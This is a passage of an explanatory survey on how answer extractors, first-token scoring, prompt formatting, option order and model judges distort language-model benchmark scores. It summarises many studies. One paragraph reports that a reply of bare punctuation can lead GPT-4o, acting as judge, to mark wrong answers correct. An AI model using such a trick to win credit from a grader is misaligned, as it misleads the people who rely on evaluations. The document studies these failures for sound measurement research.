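The smaller model leads by more than 50 points under the flexible pattern but trails by 6 under the wider set of phrases. On MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, Qwen3-32B scored from 15.3% to 68.4% depending on the pattern. On MMLU, the smallest of three Qwen3 models came first under the strict pattern and third under the wider set of phrases. An evaluator who saw the strict pattern's score of 3.3% on school arithmetic would presumably suspect the script, but the 47% that Qwen3-32B got on MMLU-Pro under the flexible pattern is plausible enough to go unchecked.

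As a remedy, Jo and colleagues give the question and the finished reply back to the model, add the word "Answer:", and take the option that now has the highest probability. On MMLU, this raised Qwen3-32B's score to 87.1%, from 82.1% with the best extractor. The model probably didn't gain these points by solving the questions again, because the score was still 86.3% when the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B did the second step on Qwen3-32B's replies, and a model of that size could hardly have worked out so many answers itself. The researchers also labeled 300 replies on which the new method and the best extractor disagreed, and their labels matched the new method far more often.

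They also argue that the three Qwen3 models now rank in order of size, but I would give this argument less weight because it assumes the ranking that the test is supposed to establish. The method also supplies answers for replies that ran out of tokens mid-reasoning, and in those cases it does more than extract an answer the model gave.

An extractor's mistakes can also distort a comparison between two versions of one model. *Same Answer, New Box* (2026) compares models before and after training that rewards answers a program can check, to examine how much of the improvement is due to format. One extractor in the study looks for an answer inside a box and returns the entire reply if it finds none. The scorer then takes the first character, so a reply that opens with the word "Answer" counts as option A. Replies that had no boxed answer but were still marked correct made up 6.99% of outputs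 before training and 4.61% after. This inflated scores more before training, which made the training look less effective than it was.

### Why first-token probabilities and text disagree

The most common form of likelihood scoring for multiple-choice questions uses only the first token of the reply. The scorer compares the probabilities of A, B, C and D at that position and records the most probable letter. This works if the model is about to write a letter, but a chat model might be about to write "Sure, the answer is B." At the first position, "Sure" might have a probability of 0.97, A 0.012 and B 0.008. The scorer then records A, even though B might have a probability of 0.9 after "Sure, the answer is".

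Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, measured how often first-token scoring and text scoring disagreed on six chat models, using a trained classifier to read the text. Even though the prompt asked for a single letter, the two methods gave different answers to 51.4% of MMLU questions for Llama2-7b and 9.0% for the larger Mixtral. Llama2-7b's accuracy was 34.9% by first token and 41.0% by text. This gap is much smaller than the rate of disagreement because the two methods can give different wrong answers to the same question. Some of the disagreements came from refusals. Llama2-7b declined to answer every question in MMLU's moral scenarios section, which text scoring counts as a complete failure, while first-token scoring still records an answer to each question. Which result is misleading depends on whether the test is meant to measure moral knowledge or what a user would receive.

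*Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger gap for Gemma-7b, which scored 30.2% by first token and 50.8% by text. Gemma usually began its replies with "Answer:", which made the answer letter the third token.

*Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways first-token scoring can fail. In *misalignment*, the most probable first token is not an option letter. In *misinterpretation*, it is an option letter used in another sense, like the "A" in "A possible answer could be C". On MMLU, the most probable first token was a valid letter 85.9% of the time for Qwen-2-7B but only 9.5% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B. Llama's first-token accuracy was still 63.1%, far above chance, so the small probabilities left for the letters still carried information about the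 correct answers. When the researchers started Llama's reply with text ending in "my answer is:", the share of valid letters rose to 99.3% and accuracy to 68.4%. For Gemma-2-9B, the same change raised accuracy from 33.9% to 72.1%.

Newer models still have this problem. On 1,000 MMLU questions, Verma found that Qwen3-14B scored 77.2% when it generated its answers. It scored 21.1%, below chance, when the scorer compared the probabilities of the answer letters at the first position after the chat template. Likelihood scoring without the chat template, and with five solved examples in the prompt, gave 75.8%, so the low score came from the position and not from the use of probabilities. The gap between generation and first-position scoring was 12.6 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.6 for Mistral-7B, so subtracting a constant cannot correct for it.

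A scorer can hide this failure by rescaling the probabilities of the permitted answers so that they add up to one. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines prompts that quote a multiple-choice question and ask the model to forecast, on a scale from 10 to 90, how many of a hundred readers would get it right. On 118 of 120 such prompts, Qwen3-4B was about to answer the quoted question instead of giving a forecast. The five permitted numbers typically had a total probability of around 10⁻¹⁵, but the scorer still turned them into a forecast. Across three Qwen3 models, these forecasts were no better than chance at predicting which questions a reader would get right. Their AUC, the probability that a question answered correctly receives a higher forecast than one answered wrongly, was 0.49. It rose to 0.62 when the researchers supplied the opening words of the forecast.

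Guo and colleagues recommend checking the total probability of the permitted answers and the most probable token before trusting such a score. A low total is a warning, but it does not prove that the score is invalid. In another of their tests, models judged whether their own answers to trivia questions were true. The words "True" and "False" had a typical combined probability below one in ten million, but comparing their probabilities still separated right answers from wrong ones well, with an AUC of 0.86.

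Scoring whole answers instead of letters does not remove the disagreement, because the model may write an answer that is not on the list. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) covers questions whose correct answer has changed over time. When the prompt began with a date and the scorer compared only the old and new answers, four models ranked the new answer higher in 61% to 81% of cases. When the same models wrote freely, the new answer appeared in 1% to 15% of cases.

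Different likelihood rules can also give opposite results. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) tested SmolLM2-1.7B before and after four-bit *quantization*, which shrinks a model by storing its weights with fewer bits. The model had to pick a true answer over an invented one in 2,000 questions. When answers were scored by the probability of their full text divided by its length, the model's score rose by 9.8 percentage points after quantization. Without the division, it rose by 0.8 points, which was not statistically significant. When answers were scored by option letters, it fell by 13.6 points, or by 7.3 when averaged over two orders of the options.

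Across all eight models, the estimates from full-text scoring and letter scoring had a correlation of only 0.10, whereas random noise alone would have lowered it only to about 0.77. All eight have fewer than two billion parameters, and models that small often cannot use lettered options properly, so larger models may well show better agreement.

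## Changing the format of the prompt

To measure the effect of a prompt's format, researchers have to change the format and run the model again, because stored replies all answer the same prompt.

### How large the effect can be

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, first had to define which formats count as equivalent. They treated a prompt as a series of fields, each with the form

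f(d) s ⟨text⟩

Here d is a descriptor such as "passage", f sets its capitalization, s is a separator such as a colon, and ⟨text⟩ is a blank for the content. Another string, such as a line break, joins the fields. Lists of options also have a label style, such as letters or Roman numerals, and a wrapper, such as parentheses. Two formats are equivalent if they have the same structure and descriptors, so a prompt with the fields "passage:" and "answer:" is equivalent to one with "PASSAGE -" and "ANSWER -". The researchers used values typical of prompts written by people and ruled out unnatural combinations.

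They called the gap in accuracy between the best and worst formats the *spread*, and measured it on 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. Every prompt contained one or five solved examples in the same format as the question. With ten random formats per task, the median spread was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest was 76, for LLaMA-2-13B. The 76-point spread is an extreme among many combinations of task and model, but 20% of the tasks had a spread of at least 15 points in every LLaMA-2 setting.

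Testing more formats can only widen the spread, so the spread across ten formats is a lower bound. Testing 320 formats on 1,000 questions each would take 320,000 model runs per task. Sclar and colleagues' search program, FormatSpread, avoids most of these runs. To find the best format, it keeps a probability distribution for each format's accuracy, draws a value from each distribution, and tests the format with the highest draw on the next batch of questions. It uses half the runs for this search and half to find the worst format. With 51,200 runs, FormatSpread came within one point of the true spread, while dividing the runs evenly among the formats came within four. A search over 320 formats gave a median spread of 17.1 points for a compressed LLaMA-2-70B and 6.4 for GPT-3.5, whose largest spread was 56. The two models were scored by different methods, so these figures don't show how much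 of the difference came from the models.

Sclar and colleagues found that the effects of format were only weakly correlated between models, so a format that hurts one model may not hurt another. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led the other by at least two points in one format, there was a 14% chance that another format would reverse the lead by at least as much. In 76% of these reversals, both leads were statistically significant. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) also found that models agreed on the best template for only about 30% of datasets. Giving every model the same prompt can therefore still favor one of them.

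### Newer models

*When Punctuation Matters* (Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2025) repeated the design on 52 tasks with eight open models of 1 to 9 billion parameters, and on ten of those tasks with two much larger models, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3. On those ten, the average spread was 16.1 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 19.0 for Qwen 2.5 7B, against 4.5 for DeepSeek V3 and 3.2 for GPT-4.1. The larger models' spread still reached 8 to 10 points on single tasks. Taking a majority vote over several formats reduced their average spread to 2.8 for DeepSeek V3 and 1.8 for GPT-4.1, but it requires running each question several times. Further training on varied formats made the small models more accurate, but it significantly reduced the spread for only one of the eight.

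Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, dispute the idea that larger models outgrow the problem. They altered the questions of six multiple-choice benchmarks and recorded the largest drop in accuracy within each type of alteration. Some of their results, in percentage points averaged over the benchmarks:

| Model | Typos, split words, extra spaces | Padding around the prompt | Paraphrases |
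|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 0.0 |

The disagreement with Seleznyov and colleagues is smaller than it looks. When typos damaged the text of the question, Claude Opus 4.5 lost only slightly less than the open models, and GPT-5 lost more than most of them. Padding the start and end of the prompt with quotation marks, spaces or line breaks is closer to a pure change of format, and both commercial models lost much less from it than the open ones did. Romanou and colleagues ran each condition once, so some of each drop may be variation between runs. They also chose the worst alteration in each group, which makes the drops larger. Both commercial models now have successors.

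*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) found that the prompt had no significant overall effect on scores on questions from the US law school admission test. The frontier models scored 97–99% with no special prompt, with an expert persona and with a constrained answer format. Scores this close to 100% leave little room for improvement, but a harmful format could still have lowered them noticeably. The small models showed no significant effect either, but their results varied too much to establish that the prompts were equivalent.

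### Separators and capital letters

Sclar and colleagues list several cases in which one small change to the format had a large effect on accuracy. In a task where the model identifies which of four kinds of stereotype a passage contains, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. The lower score is far below chance, which would happen if the model gave every passage the same rare label.

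These effects follow no simple rule. Adding a space after a double colon raised accuracy from 7.6% to 63.8% on one task, while removing one raised it from 41.8% to 61.6% on another. Changing "COMMENT" and "ANSWER" to lower case raised accuracy by ten points on one task, and changing "Passage" and "Answer" to upper case raised it by seven on another. Over two small changes in a row, accuracy kept moving in the same direction about 33% of the time, as it would if the three formats were ranked at random, so an evaluator can't find a good format by improving a bad one step by step.

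A different separator means different tokens, and these change the model's internal state. From the state of LLaMA-2-7B just before it answered, a simple classifier could tell which of ten formats the prompt had used with at least 98% accuracy. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) follows such differences through the layers of a model. If h is the internal state at some layer and Δh is the difference between two equivalent prompts, then to a first approximation the change in the log-probability of an answer satisfies

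|Δ log p| ≤ ‖∇ₕ log p‖ · ‖Δh‖

The first factor on the right, which measures how strongly the answer depends on the state, shrinks in later layers, but Δh grows and the bound does not approach zero. This helps explain why the layers do not simply cancel a change of punctuation. The bound does not predict which changes will alter an answer, because the actual effect may be far smaller.

Capitalization can also affect scoring. *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (2026) describes a test in which Gemma 3 wrote "No" but gave almost no probability to "no", the form the scorer checked. On 90 examples, starting the model's reply with "The answer is" raised the median combined probability of the two permitted answers from about 3 in 100 million to 6 in 10.

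### The order and labels of the options

*One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) gives an example of option order deciding a result. Phi-3-mini, a small model, had to choose which type of energy a radiator gives off: heat, light, solar or electrical. The researchers rotated the options so that each appeared once under every letter. The model answered A all four times, so it was right only when heat was option A. In the other three orders, heat still received 44%, 44% and 32% of the probability, and option A received the rest. The model had some information about radiators, but its bias toward A outweighed it. When each option's probability is averaged over the four orders, heat's is clearly the highest.

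*Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites work by Zheng and colleagues that identifies the letter labels themselves as a main cause of this preference. It also describes a study by Tamba of four commercial models, in which position bias was detectable only when accuracy was roughly between 60% and 95%. Above that range, a model gets nearly everything right in any order, which may be why tests with near-perfect scores show so little sensitivity to order.

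If a model favors certain labels, an evaluator can try to subtract the preference. Seleznyov and colleagues tested batch calibration, which averages each label's log-probability over many questions and subtracts that average from the label's score on each question. It significantly reduced the spread for six of the eight open models. However, a label may have a high average because it is often correct. When the researchers made one class the correct answer to 90% of the questions, performance dropped more with batch calibration than with the other methods. They measured this with the Matthews correlation coefficient instead of accuracy, because a model can get high accuracy on such a test by always choosing the common class.

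Order effects persist in some recent systems. *Typed Decision Models on Tabular Data* (2026) tested GPT-6 Luna Decisions, a model that returns a choice from a list. It gave the same decision whenever the researchers repeated a request, so random variation could not explain why its decisions changed when they reordered the options. In 92–100% of those changes, the model switched to the option now listed first. The paper also tested open-weight language models. Renaming and reordering the options changed 14–30% of their classifications of table rows, but under 7% of their verdicts on a fact-checking benchmark. Questions about models' opinions and preferences have no answer key, so order effects on those answers raise separate problems.

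On a test with an answer key, changes to individual answers can cancel out in the average score. In *Mind the Gap*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and von der Wense (2025) found that Llama 3.1 8B scored 61.5% on MMLU both with the options in their original order and on average over reordered versions. Replacing the letters with numbers gave 62.2%. But listing the options before the question cut the score to 44.5%, probably because such models process text from left to right and so have to encode the options before seeing the question.

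### The space before the answer letter

Many multiple-choice prompts end with "Answer:", and the scorer then compares the probabilities of the answer letters. A space normally follows the colon. The evaluator can include the space in the prompt and look up the probability of "D", or leave it out and look up the probability of " D", with the space attached. The text looks the same either way, but Llama 3.1 has separate tokens for "D" and " D", numbers 35 and 423 in its vocabulary. Published studies and standard evaluation software use both methods.

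Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared the two conventions on 15 open models. Joining the space to the letter raised every model's MMLU score, by up to about 2.5 points. That was enough to change the leader:

| Model | Space in the prompt | Space joined to the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 82.3% | 82.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 81.9% | 83.2% |

The same change raised Qwen 2.5 72B's score by more than 11 points on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a text. This is probably because the software produces the joined token when it processes a complete line such as "Answer: D", so the model has mostly seen that form after a colon.

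Numbered options serve as a control because Llama's software always splits a space from a digit, so both conventions look up the same token. Both gave exactly 62.21%. The effect became small and statistically insignificant when the model reasoned step by step before the scorer looked up the letter. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend joining the space to the letter. That seems sensible for likelihood scoring, but the choice doesn't arise when an evaluator reads generated text.

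### The requested form of the answer

Some tasks require structured output, such as a list of the people and places in a text. The usual score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the model's items that are correct) and recall (the share of the correct items that the model lists). The evaluator can ask for the list in JSON, in XML (which marks each item with tags), or as simple pairs within a line of text.

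*Format Matters* (Lepagnol, Ghannay and colleagues, 2026) compared these three forms on seven benchmarks with 13 open models. The choice of form changed F1 by 2 to 46 points, depending on the model and the dataset. *Lost in Formatting* (Ravikumar, Ibrahim and Batista-Navarro, 2026) ran more than 280 experiments on models further trained for such tasks, and in some cases changing only the output format shifted F1 by over 40%. The best format depended on the model family and the dataset, among other things, so a benchmark that requires JSON from every model has the same fairness problem as one with a fixed separator.

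Part of such a gap can arise because the scoring program fails to read some replies. Suppose a model finds 90% of the names in a set of texts and 90% of the names it lists are correct, which gives an F1 of 0.90. If one in five of its JSON replies lacks a bracket and the scorer discards those replies, recall falls to 72% and F1 to 0.80. With simple pairs, a formatting error might lose only one name. The requested format may also change which names the model finds, and evaluators cannot separate these two effects using the F1 score alone.

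### Low scores that came from the format

In *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*, Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce a study by Li and colleagues, which claimed to improve models by using a small router program to choose which layers to skip or repeat for each question. The study's prompt asked for the answer to a math problem "formatted strictly as `\boxed{ANSWER}`", a typesetting command that draws a box around its contents. ANSWER was meant as a placeholder, but Qwen3-8B wrote `\boxed{ANSWER}` verbatim in 43.8% of its replies to 10,000 questions.

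Westerhoff and colleagues added one solved example to the prompt: "What is 1+1?", with the answer 2 in a box. Copying almost disappeared, and accuracy rose from 22.1% to 33.7%. Because the prompt was longer, they also changed which box the grader read, but that change alone moved accuracy by at most 0.2 points.

With the same prompt, Qwen3-32B rarely copied the placeholder, but it reasoned in prose and, in 98.2% of its replies, reached the 50-token limit before writing a box. It scored 0.5%, which made it appear far worse at mathematics than the smaller model. The solved example raised its score to 34.8%, and a differently worded prompt, with its own solved example and the model's chat template, raised it to 51.4%. The solved example made no significant difference for LLaMA-3.2-3B.

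The original claim was that the router chose a better sequence of layers for each question, but its gains came from repairing these failures. When Westerhoff and colleagues used Li and colleagues' setup, the router's first choice improved accuracy only where the prompt had broken the answer format, and a single fixed arrangement of layers did better. With the corrected prompt, neither improved accuracy in that setup.

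In *Displacement Is Not Direction*, Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026) used an MMLU prompt that gave five solved examples showing only the answer, and told the model to give nothing else. Qwen3.6 began to reason anyway, and the program that extracts answers often failed to find its choice. After reading replies, the researchers concluded that the model could generally answer the questions, and they left MMLU out of its overall score.

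They compared 28 compressed versions of this model and describe the artifact as an offset common to all of them. But their correlations suggest that its size varied between versions. Versions that differed more from the original tended to score higher on MMLU (a rank correlation of +0.39) but lower on every other benchmark. For Devstral, a model without the artifact, the MMLU correlation was −0.89. Heavier compression may have made Qwen3.6 less likely to write out its reasoning, so that more of its answers were readable.

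A prompt's format can also lower a model's score when every answer is readable. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on yes/no questions about legal texts, using a benchmark's standard prompt with solved examples. GPT-5.4 scored between 36% and 67% on five tasks, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored at least 87% on all five. On one task where about half the correct answers are "yes", GPT-5.4 answered "yes" 98.7% of the time. With a simpler prompt and no examples, it answered "yes" 45.5% of the time and got 92.9% right. Removing the examples changes more than the layout, but the result shows that the low score understated the model's ability.

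### Different answers or less readable ones

A new prompt can change what the model answers and whether the extractor can read it. Let q again be the share of readable replies and a the accuracy among them, with unreadable replies marked wrong. The change in score from prompt 1 to prompt 2 is then

q₂a₂ − q₁a₁ = a₁(q₂ − q₁) + q₂(a₂ − a₁)

For Qwen3-8B, about 56% of the replies to the original prompt contained a real answer, and about 40% of those were right. With the solved example, almost every reply contained an answer, and 33.7% were right. The first term is a gain of about 17.5 points from readability, and the second is a loss of about 6 points from lower accuracy among readable replies. Together they give the observed gain of 11.6 points.

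The second term does not show that the example made the model worse at mathematics. The readable replies now include answers to questions on which the model had previously copied the placeholder, and those questions may have been harder. If the example changed only the copying, the model got about 26% of those questions right. But the example may also have changed some of the other answers. Distinguishing these possibilities would require comparing the two replies to each question, not just the totals.

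Seleznyov and colleagues compared scoring methods, and their results give some idea of how much readability can matter. Gemma 2 9B's accuracy had an average standard deviation across formats of 16 points when the model generated its answers, but only 1.5 points when the scorer took the option with the highest probability. All eight open models varied more when generating answers, though the difference was small for Llama 3.2 1B. Seleznyov and colleagues therefore recommend ranking options by probability where possible, though this can hide failures that a user would notice.

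Sclar and colleagues used probability ranking for their main results, including the 76-point spread. In those experiments, the format changed which option had the highest probability, and no extractor was involved, so unreadable replies cannot explain all of the sensitivity to format. Researchers still dispute how much of the sensitivity found in other studies comes from the model and how much comes from the scorer.

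## Checking scores against human and model readers

Evaluators can separate the model's share of this sensitivity from the extractor's by giving the replies to a reader who can recognize an answer in any form. If a new format changes the extractor's score but not the reader's, the extractor caused the change.

### Twelve templates and a model judge

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates for each. The multiple-choice templates differed in their instructions, option labels and reply formats. One specified the reply "I have chosen option [choice]", while another just ended with "Response:". The researchers scored the models by a conventional method and again with a model judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash. The judge received the question, the correct answer and the reply, and decided whether the reply matched the correct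 answer.

On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2-9B's conventional score ranged from 25% (chance) to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When the judge scored its answers, its accuracy averaged 90%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. A second judge, GPT-4o-mini, gave almost identical figures.

The researchers also ranked the models under each template and compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when the rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, conventional scoring covered only the four open models, so the fair comparison is with the judge's results for those four.

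| Benchmark | Conventional scoring, four models | Judge, same four models | Judge, all seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

The last column makes the judge look better than it should. On ARC-Challenge, all three commercial models were more accurate than all four open ones, and a gap like that usually remains whichever template is used. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the correlation for the four open models is still only 0.50. Swapping two neighbors in a ranking of four lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.8, so the templates still ranked these models quite differently.

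On these three benchmarks, the conventional method was likelihood scoring, which does not use the generated replies that the judge read. The comparisons on the other benchmarks are closer to re-scoring the same replies. On NarrativeQA, which asks about novels and film scripts, the conventional scorer counts shared words, so "Fifty years" earns only half credit if the reference answer is "50 years". The average rank correlation was 0.59 with this scorer and 0.87 with the judge. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, the conventional scorer simplifies expressions algebraically before comparing them, and it was as stable as the judge, with a correlation of 0.96 for both.

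Seleznyov and colleagues had found the opposite for the same model, whose scores varied much less under likelihood scoring. The two studies used different tasks and templates, but it is hard to explain both results by a change in what the model knows. More likely, each scorer handled some formats badly. This may also explain the 76-point spread that Sclar and colleagues found with likelihood scoring. Hua and colleagues did not test those formats, but when they used the judge to score an older model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, the standard deviation of its scores fell from 14 points to 2.

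### Stable averages and unstable answers

To check the judge, three students read one model's replies to 50 questions from each benchmark, under all 12 templates. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, their majority verdicts agreed almost perfectly with the judge's (Cohen's kappa of at least 0.97). On NarrativeQA, the kappa was only 0.67, but agreement among the students was about as low.

The students' labels also show how often the template affected whether an answer was marked right. The verdict was the same under all 12 templates for 86% of the ARC-Challenge questions, but for only 52% of the GPQA questions. A faulty extractor cannot explain the changes on the other 24 of the 50 GPQA questions, because the students read the replies themselves. Chance variation between runs is not a good explanation either, because Gemma-2 always chose the most probable token. Some of the changes may reflect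 unclear replies, since the students were told to mark ambiguous answers wrong. Even so, Hua and colleagues' conclusion that templates have minimal impact on correctness is too strong for GPQA.

With 12 templates, each question has many chances to change, so it is also useful to know how often two templates disagree. Let d be the share of questions on which two templates lead to different verdicts, and p the share of answers that are right. Kappa across the templates is then

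κ = 1 − d / (2p(1 − p))

For GPQA, agreement between two templates (κ) is 0.67. If Gemma-2's accuracy was between 30% and 50%, the templates disagreed on about 14% to 16% of the questions. For ARC-Challenge, κ is 0.77 and accuracy was about 90%, so they disagreed on about 4%.

As with reordered options, these changes can cancel out in the average. If each template gains about as many correct answers as it loses, and the changes are independent, the score on n questions has a standard deviation across templates of

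√(d / 2n)

With 1,000 questions, roughly the size of ARC-Challenge, and d at 4%, this gives about 0.5 percentage points. Hua and colleagues observed the same figure with the judge. Their very stable average is therefore compatible with a model whose individual answers change from template to template, as long as no template is better overall. This instability has little effect on a ranking based on a large test, but it matters more to someone who asks the model a single question or to a researcher who studies which questions a model gets wrong.

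### Does readability explain the format effect?

In *Format Sensitivity Index*, Mehta (2026) measured how much of the format effect goes along with unreadable output. Four models answered 200 questions from each of seven benchmarks. Each question appeared in five *wrappers*, templates that put different formatting around the same content, and each model answered every version five times, for a total of 140,000 replies. The Format Sensitivity Index is a model's accuracy under its best wrapper minus its accuracy under its worst, averaged over the benchmarks. A second index applies the same calculation to the share of replies the extractor could read.

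| Model | Range of accuracy | Range of readability |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.763 | 0.969 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.554 | 0.743 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.221 | 0.284 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.024 | 0.003 |

Phi-4 did worst with a wrapper that asked for a JSON object and forbade Markdown. It began 85.3% of its replies with a Markdown code fence, the marks that set off a block of code. The extractor could read only 2.8% of the replies, and accuracy was 0.7%. Leaving out the unreadable replies would not have made the score good, because only a quarter of the readable ones were right.

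Mehta then fitted a regression that allowed for differences between models, benchmarks and wrappers. Readability explained 82% of the remaining variation in accuracy, and each extra percentage point of readable replies was associated with 0.82 more points of accuracy. The scoring rule guarantees much of this relationship, so it is not strong evidence that unreadable output causes the format effect. Because the scorer marks unreadable replies wrong, accuracy is again qa, where q is the share of replies that are readable and a is the accuracy among them. If a stays near 0.8 while q changes, the slope will be about 0.8 whatever the unreadable replies contain. The table fits this pattern, since the range of accuracy for the three most sensitive models is between 75% and 79% of the range of readability.

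The regression therefore shows where the models lost points, but not whether they knew the answers. Mehta also limited replies to 24 tokens, although one wrapper included an instruction to reason before answering, so some replies probably ended before the model reached an answer. Re-scoring the stored replies with an extractor that ignores code fences would show how much the fences lowered the scores. Four models are also too few to attribute Qwen's stability to its size, though it is by far the largest.

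### Extractors compared with human readers

In *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025) compared three scoring methods with human readers: a list of 18 text patterns, first-token probabilities, and xFinder, a language model trained to extract answers. Eight models of 1 to 8 billion parameters answered multiple-choice questions under four kinds of prompt. Four annotators read 1,000 of the replies and recorded the option given in each, or that there was no valid answer. The researchers then used Cohen's kappa to measure how well each method agreed with the annotators.

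| Prompt | Text patterns | First-token probabilities | xFinder (8 billion parameters) | Between annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No format instructions | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Reasoning before the answer | 0.84 | not applicable | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Fixed answer format | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Solved examples | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

All the methods work well when the prompt fixes the answer format, which makes the scores more reliable, but the models then perform slightly worse. With xFinder as the scorer, they were 1.7 percentage points less accurate on a corrected version of MMLU when they had to use a fixed format than when they could answer freely. The difference was 2.5 points on science and mathematics questions and small on humanities questions. The effect may be different for larger models, which Molfese and colleagues did not test.

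When xFinder disagreed with the annotators, it had usually assigned an option to a reply that they considered invalid. In one such reply, the model reasoned that most Venus figurines come from Europe but then wrote "Answer: B. Africa." Molfese and colleagues built 1,000 replies with this kind of contradiction, and the larger xFinder model rejected only 1.9% of them. This may not be an error, since many examiners would mark only the final answer. xFinder also rejected only 10.9% of another 1,000 replies that argued for several options at once, which is harder to defend.

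A more serious fault is that xFinder sometimes answers the question itself. The researchers gave it replies that did not commit to any option. With one such wording, the larger xFinder model assigned an option on 59% of the MMLU questions, and 68% of the assigned options were correct, far above the 25% expected from guessing. The evaluated model then gets credit for xFinder's knowledge. With another wording, the smaller xFinder model assigned an option even more often but was right only 23% of the time, so its choices would look more like random guesses.

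In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) asked 36 open models to answer questions from 15 benchmarks and end each reply with "Final answer:" and the answer. They compared a standard rule-based scorer's judgments with labels from a large language model, which agreed with human annotators 97.5% of the time. This let them separate parsing failures, where the scorer can't find the final answer, from matching failures, where it finds the answer but judges it wrongly against the reference.

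On mathematics, the rules underestimated Llama-3 70B by 30.4 percentage points, 29.0 of which came from parsing failures. On multiple-choice questions, they underestimated Qwen-3 32B by 23.8 points, but only 0.5 of those came from parsing failures. Qwen-3 32B fell by an average of about 18 places in the ranking of 36 models, while Gemma-3 4B rose by six.

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues propose a small judge with 210 million parameters, based on BERT, a type of model that classifies text instead of writing a reply. They trained it on about a million labeled answers. On multiple-choice questions, its verdicts matched the labels 97.7% of the time, compared with 88.8% for the rules. On questions about a supplied passage, the judge matched the labels 89.2% of the time and the rules 73.0%. Using the judge only when the rules failed to find an answer raised agreement on the passage questions from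 73.0% to just 75.2%, because most of the rules' errors there came from failing to match an answer they had found.

The same large model labeled both the training data and the test data, so the small judge may have learned some of the large model's mistakes. Differences of a point or two between judges are also smaller than the 2.5% disagreement between the model's labels and human labels. But the small judge's advantage over the rules is too large for these problems to explain.

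The results also show why accuracy alone can be a poor measure of a judge. BLEURT, an older neural scorer, agreed with 80% of the labels on very hard competition problems but only 18% on easy arithmetic problems, as one would expect if it marked almost every answer wrong.

### Errors of model judges

A model judge's verdict is also generated text that a program has to read. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) describes an evaluation of an AI dental hygiene coach in which each judge had to give 8,400 scores. One judge, Qwen3.8-27B, omitted 54 scores and gave 671 that were not on the permitted scale. Repeating the requests for the missing scores at temperature zero produced the same gaps. The researchers rounded the off-scale scores to the nearest permitted value, a fallback rule like those used for multiple-choice answers.

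Model judges sometimes accept replies with no content. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that a reply of only punctuation, such as a colon, could lead GPT-4o to mark up to 35% of wrong answers correct. This error matters especially in format studies, because a format that makes a model return fragments could receive credit for them.

A judge comparing two replies may favor the one it sees first, the longer one or the one with more elaborate formatting. Recent measurements suggest that position and length bias have become smaller. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), all 21 judges had a length bias below 0.011, about a tenth of the effects reported for models from 2023, and several newer judges had a very small position bias. But *Judging the Judges* (2026) still found style biases from 0.10 to 0.76 before any correction. It also found that length bias differed between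 model families, so a correction designed for one judge may not work for another.

A judge can have low bias and still be inaccurate. *Reliability without Validity* reports judges' agreement with the correct verdicts on JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons. Kappa ranged from 0.31 for GPT-4o to 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.6, with GPT-5.4 at 0.61.

### Rewording the judge's instructions

Even if a model judge removes the effect of the evaluated model's prompt, the judge's own prompt may still affect the score. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) tested 25 judges with pairs of instructions such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" They gave each judge the same items under both wordings and repeated one wording unchanged. The effect of rewording is the agreement between two runs of the same wording minus the agreement between the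 two wordings. Without that subtraction, the judge's random variation would count as sensitivity to wording.

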